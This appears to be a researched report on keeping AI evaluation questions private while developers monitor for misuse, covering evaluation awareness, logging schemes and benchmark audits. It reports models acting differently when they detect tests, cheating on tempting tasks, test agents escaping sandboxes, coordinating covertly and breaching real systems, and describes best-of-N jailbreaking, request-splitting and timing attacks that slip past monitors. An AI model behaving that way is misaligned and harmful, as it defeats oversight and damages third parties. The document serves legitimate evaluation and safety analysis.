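An enclave or encryption hides the format and the topic, but the developer generally still knows who is running the test and when.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and the services that run them, has rules about most of these clues. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids providers from identifying Artificial Analysis' traffic by account, API key, internet address, request headers, content or traffic pattern and then serving it differently. The rules also ban giving that traffic reserved hardware or a different version of the model. The speed tests run every six hours from a single Google Cloud region, so a provider that wanted to recognise them would have a regular pattern to look for.

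Artificial Analysis checks for cheating by sending identical requests from its main account and from separate accounts that it creates and uses as an ordinary developer would. If the results differ materially, it investigates and may then publish the results from the separate accounts, remove the provider from its rankings or announce what happened.

### The costs of unnamed accounts and decoys

An anonymous account makes it harder for the developer to give the evaluator a more cautious model, but the evaluator loses most of its other protections. Without zero data retention, its questions would go into the ordinary logs. The evaluator also couldn't test an unreleased model this way, or one without safety filters, because developers give these only to testers they know. The method therefore suits only questions the evaluator is willing to expose.

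Testing without permission may also break the developer's terms of service. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Their terms prohibited, for instance, bypassing a model's refusals in order to study national security threats. Researchers who did so risked account suspension or legal action.

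Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour, under which developers would protect people who test in good faith. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. If testers had to register their accounts in advance to qualify, their tests would no longer be anonymous, and the developer could treat their traffic differently.

An evaluator can add decoys, questions it doesn't score, to hide which questions it cares about or to hide that it is running a test at all. Decoys that hide which questions matter have to resemble the real ones. If only 400 of 4,000 questions about viruses count, a developer studying them would have to do ten times as much work to learn what the evaluator was looking for. But 4,000 questions about viruses make it more obvious than 400 would that a test is under way. Hiding the test takes decoys that look like everyday use, such as requests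 for recipes or help with spreadsheets, and a classifier could easily separate these from the virus questions.

Decoys also don't prevent contamination. A developer that trains on all 4,000 questions has trained on the 400 that count, at little extra cost. The evaluator has to write convincing decoys and pay for ten times as many answers.

Sending questions slowly takes more time but no extra money. An evaluator with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests could send its 400 questions at 20 a day, which might look like ordinary use. An evaluator with less than a week before a release would have to send at least 80 each working day.

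### The model can recognise a test

No privacy technology can hide the questions from the model that answers them, and the model may detect that it is being tested. This can happen without the developer arranging it or even knowing about it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

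These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test on its own, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They regard the scores as an upper bound, though the scores would be too low if a model hid what it knew. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's traffic.

A model may behave differently, and sometimes worse, when it recognises a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. All six did worse on the test than in the real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

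The OpenAI researchers think that what the models guessed about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

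Other evidence suggests that models behave better under test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

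Developers' own measurements don't yet show how much test awareness distorts results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

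An evaluator can check how recognisable its private questions are as tests before using them, without showing them to the developer. The four models with published weights that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.78 and 0.81, not far behind most of the commercial ones. An evaluator could run one of these models on its own machines, ask it which questions look like a test, and rewrite the obvious ones. A newer commercial model might still recognise some that the older model missed.

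### Leaks from the evaluator's side

Questions can also leak through the people who write them, check them and grade the answers for the evaluator. Many of these people may be contractors who also work for AI developers. A biologist might write test questions in March and training examples for a developer in April. Even without copying anything, the biologist could write about the same laboratory mistakes in the same style, which would partly train the developer's model for the test.

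The company running the test can have the same conflict. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of tests run by private companies that curate data, and gives Scale AI's rankings as an example. Scale AI funds and develops those rankings itself, and it also prepares training data for AI developers. In 2024 it said it planned to have trusted outside organisations help review its work.

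An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by showing each person only part of the test. If 20 writers each see only their own 20 questions, one careless writer exposes 5% of a 400-question set. For a model that gets 50% of unseen questions right and 95% of leaked ones, that leak would raise the score by a little over 2 points. The staff who assemble and grade the test still need to see all of it, and they may later take jobs at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for outside groups working on the company's premises.

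Publications leak information about the hidden questions more gradually. Readers want examples, and each example shows developers the style and difficulty of the hidden ones. Detailed descriptions of the topics and scoring method have a similar but smaller effect. An evaluator can reduce the leak by publishing only questions that it will never use again.

### Limits an evaluator can set

The evaluator has most control over the number of runs. It can agree with the developer beforehand on how many versions it will test, and have the developer name the version it intends to release before anyone sees a score. If the evaluator tests one version once, the developer can't pick the best of several scores.

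Coarser scores offer limited protection. Blum and Hardt's proof that repeated submissions can defeat an ordinary leaderboard still applies when the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 5 points on a 400-question test. Even a "pass" or "fail" can mislead if the developer may try again. Suppose the pass mark on that test is 52.5% and each version's true accuracy is 50%. One version has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck, but if the developer submits 27 versions with independent errors, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will pass.

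Using each question set only once prevents a developer from applying what it learned in one round to the next. An evaluator with 1,200 questions could run three rounds of 400. But comparisons between models become less precise, because one set may happen to be easier. If two models take different sets and each gets about half right, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, compared with 1.6 points in the earlier example, where both versions answered the same questions. ARC Prize replaces its questions roughly once a year and accepts some reuse in between.

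When a model is tested through its developer's API, the developer may see the hidden questions in its logs. For this reason, Scale AI normally ranks a model only if its developer has never had a model tested on those questions before, according to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Scale AI allows exceptions for major releases when it thinks the risk is low, and shows those models in grey with a warning. Without an exception, a developer that has already had a weak model tested can't enter a better one until Scale AI writes new questions, which it said it hoped to do several times a year.

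## How can developers watch for misuse without reading the questions?

Developers have to guard against misuse by their users, and an evaluator's questions can look exactly like an attacker's. After Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect in June 2026, ARC Prize refused to send the company its private tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems that search customers' text for signs of misuse without showing it to company staff.

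### Why developers want to compare requests

The safety checks that work with zero data retention (ZDR) judge each request separately and then discard it, so an attacker can get past them by splitting a harmful task across several requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question on its own could be an innocent one from a student.

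A system that discards each request after checking it cannot combine clues from several requests. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are five times as likely as other customers to ask a question of this kind. One such question raises the chance that the sender is an attacker to about 1 in 2,000, far too low to justify blocking anyone. Six independent clues of the same strength raise it to about 61%. The true figure would be lower because real clues overlap, since a security consultant asks all of these questions at work.

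Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If one variation in 100 gets past the model's refusals, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. A developer that can see all 300 together will easily recognise the attack.

Stolen login details are another reason to keep records. A thief who uses a bank's API key may send requests that each look ordinary, and the developer can notice the theft only by comparing them with the bank's usual requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September 2026, which targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

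An evaluator's key would be especially valuable to a thief if it gave access to a model without safeguards. If the developer had also agreed to store nothing, it could not find out afterwards what the thief had asked.

A good test of dangerous knowledge contains the same questions as dangerous use, so developers can't rely on filters to recognise tests. Anthropic's classifiers handled tests badly when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. They screened each prompt and either refused suspicious ones or passed them to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, they refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals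 as failures.

An evaluator that wants to know what the model itself can do therefore needs the filters turned off. This leaves the developer with less protection against misuse of that account than of any other, and more reason to want a log.

Disguising a test makes it look more like misuse. OpenAI's warning signs include users who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or present threats as routine research. An evaluator that spreads its questions over several accounts to hide the test from the developer does much the same.

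### When models under test broke into real systems

Developers also want records of what the models themselves do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that two unreleased models had escaped from the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

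Checking only one agent's requests would not have revealed the coordination. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to figure out how the test's scorer worked, so evaluators may need to protect their scoring methods from the model as well as from the developer.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI was running an internal test, so it could keep and read logs without compromising an outside evaluator's privacy. Records of the agents' messages made a detailed investigation possible, but OpenAI did not use them to stop the attack in time.

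On 30 July, Anthropic reported three more incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces them to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In one, a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. It also halted external cyber evaluations, so outside testers temporarily lost access.

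These breaches are good evidence for letting developers keep logs if Anthropic found them in its own logs. If a victim or an evaluator found them, they show only that somebody should keep a record. The dates also suggest that 30 days is a short time to keep logs. At least three months passed between the earliest evaluation and Anthropic's announcement, and April logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted by the end of May, except for anything the company had flagged.

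The incidents caused by misconfiguration, in which models did harm through network connections they shouldn't have had, suggest a different safeguard. An evaluator that runs a model's programs on its own machines can block and record every outgoing connection. The developer can't, because it sees only the commands the model writes. Connection records would reveal an escape without anyone reading the test questions. They wouldn't reveal an employee of the evaluator copying down instructions for making a toxin, so they can replace only part of the monitoring that developers want.

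### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied the 30-day rule to both from 9 June 2026 on every platform that offered them, overriding ZDR. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud company, so an evaluator could at least choose who held its questions.

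ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. Many business customers had similar objections. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

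In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would instead keep offering ZDR for its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

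The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution", The Stack reported. Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR.

Both systems have since become available to some customers. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, but by late November only a small group of companies had it and OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT.com. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, but none of the November reports cited here mentions one. Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November.

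ARC Prize eventually tested a Fable model, and its *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still requires ZDR from every provider it tests, so Anthropic presumably granted it, perhaps by extending the temporary arrangement to the newer model. The public beta of EFS was then still two weeks away.

It is less clear which tasks produced an earlier score. In July, more than a month before Anthropic offered the temporary exemption, The Decoder reported that Fable-class models had reached about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. But the same article gives the previous record as 7.8%, which suggests that the 20% was not an official result on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize could have used the public tasks, which it has no reason to hide.

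ARC Prize kept refusing at least until the exemption arrived, almost three months later. It could wait because it tests released models and developers like to announce good ARC-AGI scores. An evaluator with a week to test a model before release has much less bargaining power, and refusing might mean that nobody outside the developer runs its test.

### How Private Safety Processing and EFS work

In both systems, a question follows roughly this path:

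1. The evaluator sends the question. The developer's servers decrypt it, check it by itself and produce an answer.
2. The question and answer go into storage that the customer controls. Any temporary copies on the developer's side should then disappear.
3. Automated software opens the stored text and examines many exchanges together.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends out an alert without the text.
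5. The customer looks up the exchanges behind the alert and decides what to tell the developer.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in an option under development | In the customer's account at Amazon or Google, with Microsoft's cloud planned |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, including for text on OpenAI's servers | The customer |
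| What reads the stored text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs on some platforms |
| What the developer receives | The category and severity of the alert | An alert and other monitoring data, without prompts or responses |
| Who can read flagged text | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, and Anthropic if the customer shares it |

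EFS keeps the 30-day rule but changes where the text is stored. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, among other things. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

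An alert in EFS is a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, it lists a category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic said the flags went directly to the customer. By November, Turow was saying that Anthropic would also get an alert but couldn't open the related data.

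An evaluator has to set up EFS carefully. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. If an evaluator chose only its own storage, Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to read its flagged questions.

How far back the software looks also matters. If it raises an alert after ten related requests and looks back 30 days, an attacker who sends one request every four days will never trigger it, because at most eight requests fall within that period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic had not disclosed how far back the software looks, and had argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period" without explaining why that should be 30 days. Evaluators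 asked to accept storage could reasonably ask for that explanation.

### What the alerts reveal about a test

Banks and law firms helped Anthropic design EFS, and their needs differ from an evaluator's. A bank doesn't mind if Anthropic learns that one of its agents behaved suspiciously on a particular day, but an evaluator may need to keep even the subject of a test secret.

Suppose each alert has one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity. That makes 32 possible labels, so each label carries at most five bits of information. If every question in a 400-question test triggered an alert, the developer would receive at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is far too little to reconstruct the questions, but it would show, for example, that 160 were about biology, 120 about chemistry and 120 about hacking. A developer could use this to decide which subject to work on before the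 next round. Fewer alerts, each covering a whole session, would reveal less.

The developer could also learn how well its safeguards worked, because it knows from billing how many requests the evaluator sent. If 310 of 400 dangerous questions caused alerts, it would know before the evaluator published anything that its monitor had missed about a quarter of them.

The software that produces the labels has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, another article in The Batch, distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". When the article appeared in August, neither company had published the criteria for flagging text or an independent audit of its design. A developer that controls the criteria could add a narrow category, such as questions about one particular pathogen, and learn from the alerts whether the test included such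 questions. An evaluator would want a fixed, published list of categories and notice of any change.

Alerts can also interrupt a test. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to take action against an account, and a customer can share the relevant text if it wants to appeal. This is fair to a company that can show an investigator one harmless conversation, but an evaluator suspended halfway through a bioweapons test would have to reveal its questions or abandon the test. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms. The evaluator could avoid the problem by agreeing with OpenAI before the test that alerts in certain categories won't lead to suspension.

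For the developer, a different weakness of EFS is that the customer's own staff review the alerts. This works well when one employee of a bank misbehaves and the bank wants to know. But if the evaluator itself were misusing a model without safeguards, it would be reviewing its own conduct. Anthropic would see that an alert was in a serious category, but not whether the evaluator's explanation was true.

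Even so, either system would be a large improvement on an ordinary log, because the developer's staff can't browse the questions and a forgotten copy is less likely to reach a training set. Help Net Security reports that data under EFS isn't used to train Anthropic's classifiers either, so an evaluator's questions can't improve the filters under test that way. But as with ordinary ZDR, a developer willing to cheat could still copy the questions while answering them.

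Small evaluators may also have trouble getting access. Completing Anthropic's application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, doesn't guarantee it. Neither company has announced a version for evaluators or said whether the systems will cover unreleased models.

### Letting the evaluator keep the log

A developer could leave the only readable log with the evaluator and ask to see it after an incident, using hashes to check that the evaluator hadn't changed it. As each exchange passes through the developer's server, the server calculates a hash of the question and answer and keeps only that. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so 400 exchanges need less than 13 kilobytes. After an incident, an investigator hashes each entry in the evaluator's log and compares the results with the stored hashes. An altered entry won't match any stored hash, and a missing entry leaves a stored hash unmatched.

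The developer could guess a question, hash it and look for a match, though it would need to guess the model's answer as well. The evaluator can prevent this by attaching a long random string to each request, in a field that the model doesn't see. The developer includes the string in the hash, then discards the string along with the text.

These records can reveal a stolen key without anyone reading the questions. If the developer has 412 hashes for a day on which the evaluator sent 400 questions, somebody else sent the other 12. A log kept by the evaluator's own program wouldn't contain the text of those 12. EFS handles this better because the service sends the text to the customer's storage no matter who sent it, so the evaluator could read what the thief had asked.

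For a test with fixed written questions, the two sides could prevent such use altogether. The evaluator gives the developer a list of hashes, each made from a question and its random string, and the server refuses any request that isn't on the list. A thief who had the key but not the questions couldn't use the key. This won't work for a test where an AI agent takes many steps, because each request depends on the result of the one before. The list also doesn't stop a dishonest evaluator, which could put anything on it.

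Developers can object that evaluator-held logs help only after the harm is done, and only if someone notices it. This objection is strong for a model that can attack computer systems within hours. An evaluator can reply that the Hugging Face attack succeeded although the developer had its own records, and that developers know their outside testers by name and can hold them to a contract. The evaluator can also keep its log for years, since the questions are its own. Such a log would have been more useful than one kept for 30 days in the case of a breach in April that came to light in July.

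### Sealing the log with a third party

An evaluator might refuse to open its log, or destroy it. The two sides could encrypt the log and split the key among the developer, the evaluator and an independent body, so that any two of them can open it.

One way to split a key uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 37. A program picks a random slope, say 5, and takes the line y = 37 + 5x. The developer gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 42. The independent body gets 47, the height at x = 2, and the evaluator gets 52, the height at x = 3. Someone with only the 42 can't work out the key, because a line through that point could start at any height. Someone with both 42 and 47 can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step and so started at 37. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

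The developer can't open the log alone, but after a serious incident the independent body can overrule an evaluator who wants to keep it closed. The agreement has to define what counts as serious. A report from a victim would clearly qualify, but a vague phrase such as "suspected misuse" would let the developer ask for the log of almost any weapons test.

Developers would worry about delay. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so an independent body that meets monthly would be useless in an emergency. The body would need staff who could answer at night. Evaluators would worry that it might give in to a large company or a court order. But the body would hold only a share of a key, so it would be a much less attractive target than an escrow organisation that held the models themselves. Sealing the log also wouldn't stop the developer's server from keeping a second copy.

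### Checking the testers

Developers can also rely on knowing who the testers are. Charnock and colleagues suggest screened staff and temporary accounts. Developers can also issue keys that work only from named machines and cap the number of requests. A cap of 2,000 requests would make a stolen key much less useful for a long hacking campaign, though a few answers about a toxin might be enough to do harm.

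OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began embedded assessments with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI provides a secure environment on its own premises and has set rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. A thief would have to get into the building as well as steal a password. But any private questions the testers bring would be running on OpenAI's systems, so the arrangement gives OpenAI more assurance but doesn't make the evaluators' questions any more secret.

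Vetting protects against bad intentions, but the July incidents had a different cause. Because a trustworthy tester can still misconfigure a sandbox, developers would want records of what a model did even from testers they trust completely.

### Monitoring inside an enclave

If the model and the monitoring software both run in an enclave, the questions can stay hidden from the developer, and only alerts leave it. In a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues more generally that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' text. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

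On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed trial of Private Inference, which hides customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI while its computers process them. iXBT.com compares it to Apple's method of handling Siri requests in the cloud. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, which customers were testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost. The project's leader said that OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand it.

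Private Inference could close the main gap in Private Safety Processing, because OpenAI's ordinary servers would no longer see the question while answering it. The evaluator would still depend on the monitoring software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about private AI services in general. Attestation can show which monitoring program is running, but that doesn't help much if nobody outside OpenAI knows what the program does.

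Developers have a good reason not to publish the classifier, since attackers could study it and learn to avoid it. The redaction method from the Google DeepMind pilot might offer a compromise. The developer would hide the classifier's weights but publish the short code that writes the alert, and the evaluator would confirm that only a label from a fixed list could leave the enclave. If the enclave released one of eight categories once per test, the developer would get three bits instead of the 2,000 in the earlier example.

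Classifier updates are harder to settle, because attackers change their methods and a developer may want to change its classifier during a test. Freezing the classifier for a single known evaluator until the test ends seems acceptable, because the developer can keep updating the monitors for everyone else.

A monitor in an enclave also has to flag departures from the agreed test. In a test of hacking skills, nearly every request deserves a label of "cyber, high severity", so the developer learns nothing new from that alert. More useful alerts would report a request from an unfamiliar machine, an attempt to reach an address outside the sandbox, or a sudden run of questions about pathogens. The evaluator could agree to these alerts with little risk to its questions, since a test that went to plan would trigger none.

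## What is lost when nobody outside can check the test?

Hiding questions from the developer usually means hiding them from everyone else too, including people who could spot a mistake. A question may be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong, so a model can fail for giving the right answer. A developer whose model keeps failing a question on a public test can look it up and complain, but the evaluator has to find its own mistakes in a hidden one. Two 2026 audits, one of a private test and one of a public test, give an idea of how many mistakes an evaluator can miss.

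### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of private mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for them and could read most of them. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had checked every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

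Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. If 42% of the problems had errors in 2024, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing at most one faulty problem. Some of the gap may come from problems Epoch AI had added since then, or from the two reviews counting different things as errors. But the second reviewers probably also missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and someone who checks a solution without working it out from scratch can easily accept a wrong answer.

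Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and reports that the corrected test ranks models in much the same order but gives all of them higher scores. The errors therefore did little harm to comparisons between models, but they matter more for a safety test with a pass mark. Suppose a government restricts any model that scores at least 50% on a biosecurity test, and a third of the answer key is wrong. A model that knows 70% of the answers would score about 47% and escape the restriction.

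SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 software repair tasks. Each task gives the model a bug report from a real open-source project, and test programs then check the model's code. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 older tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

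In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the test programs required details that the task description never mentioned. One task calls for a diagram tool that can read Python's type hints, but its test programs reject any solution without a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the test programs checked for features that the description left out.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole set, and OpenAI audited only part of the set. The best score was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had learned about the fixes in training. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

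| | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read the questions | Epoch AI, its writers and reviewers, and OpenAI (12 problems are now public) | Anyone |
| Review before release | Expert mathematicians checked every problem | Three engineers reviewed each task |
| Time from release to the audit's results | 19 months | 18 months |
| Faults found | Errors in 42% of problems | Serious faults in at least 16% of tasks |
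| Who can check the audit | Epoch AI and people it lets in | Anyone |

Publishing SWE-bench Verified did little to speed up the discovery of its errors, since both it and FrontierMath were in use for about a year and a half before their audits. But readers can check the audit of a public test. OpenAI had a stake in the result, since its own models compete on SWE-bench Verified, though anyone who doubts its account of the "get_annotation" task can look up the task itself. With FrontierMath, readers have to trust Epoch AI's count of the errors and its corrections.

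OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath was only a partial safeguard against faulty questions. A developer with exclusive access can notice that a problem is faulty and ignore it, while its competitors keep trying to work out why their models fail it. In a double-blind test like the one Trask and colleagues ran with Google DeepMind, no developer can see the questions, so only the evaluator and its suppliers might notice a bad one.

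An evaluator can still use OpenAI's method on a hidden test by looking most closely at the questions that strong models keep failing. OpenAI did this again with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of coding tasks, after the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It used software to examine the models' attempts and flag tasks that were probably faulty. As with grading, an evaluator that uses an AI model for this should run it on its own machines.

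### Scores that outsiders can't repeat

Even if every question is sound, a score can depend on details that the evaluator doesn't report. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which Epoch AI varied how it ran tests. One model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

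Someone who gets a different score on a public test can rerun it under the original conditions and their own to find the cause. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes its code, its exact instructions to the model and the limit of a million tokens per problem. Outsiders can try that procedure on the 12 public problems and read records of models' attempts at them, but they can't reproduce the main score, which comes from the private problems.

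### Private companies that write the tests

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, by Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini, argues that secrecy is especially risky when the evaluator does business with the companies it ranks. Its main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers it ranks. Such a company has a reason to choose questions that favor its customers, and outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell whether it did.

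Bansal and Maini also think an honest company could favour its customers by accident. If the same people write a developer's training examples and later grade its model, they may prefer answers in the style they taught it. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini fine-tuned two copies of a Mistral model on answers to the same 10,000 instructions, one on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' replies to 805 other prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49.3% of the time.

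The difference of nearly 12 points is too large to be chance. But both judges were AI models grading imitations of themselves, and human graders who had worked on a model's training data might show a weaker preference. The experiment makes the bias plausible but doesn't measure its size in any real ranking. Bansal and Maini suggest that private evaluators declare their financial ties and separate their training-data work from their evaluation work, as banks must do with some of their departments.

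Scale AI doesn't seem to have published a reply to the essay. Bansal and Maini themselves give the usual defence of private tests, which is that developers can't easily train on them or tune models to them, and that the companies can pay experts to write better questions. Epoch AI has answered similar complaints about FrontierMath by arguing that a test of this size is expensive and that an industry sponsor makes it more useful. It promises to tell the public and contributors about sponsors from the start. Fortune (2025) quotes Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, as saying that a hold-out set unseen by OpenAI lets Epoch AI verify models' abilities independently.

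The hold-out set is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that OpenAI trained on the solutions. It doesn't help with an evaluator's own mistakes or incentives, because outsiders can't read the hold-out questions either.

### Faults the developer can't fix

Secrecy can also slow safety work. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous help with 40 of 400 questions about pathogens. To fix the problem, the developer needs to know why it happened. The model might have answered because a user falsely claimed to be a vaccine researcher, or because it failed to detect the danger in a question written in Portuguese. If the developer learns only the score, it may make the model refuse more biology questions of every kind, which would annoy students and might not fix the fault.

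The developer also can't effectively contest a result without seeing the test behind it. If a government delayed a release because of those 40 failures, the developer would want to show that some of the answers were harmless, much as OpenAI showed that test programs were rejecting working code.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for guarantees that developers won't log its tests, but it also notes that developers could improve their safeguards if they knew about specific attacks that worked. The institute said it still had to work out with companies how much to share so that they could fix problems without learning its full testing method. It was also still deciding how to tell a developer about findings that affect national security.

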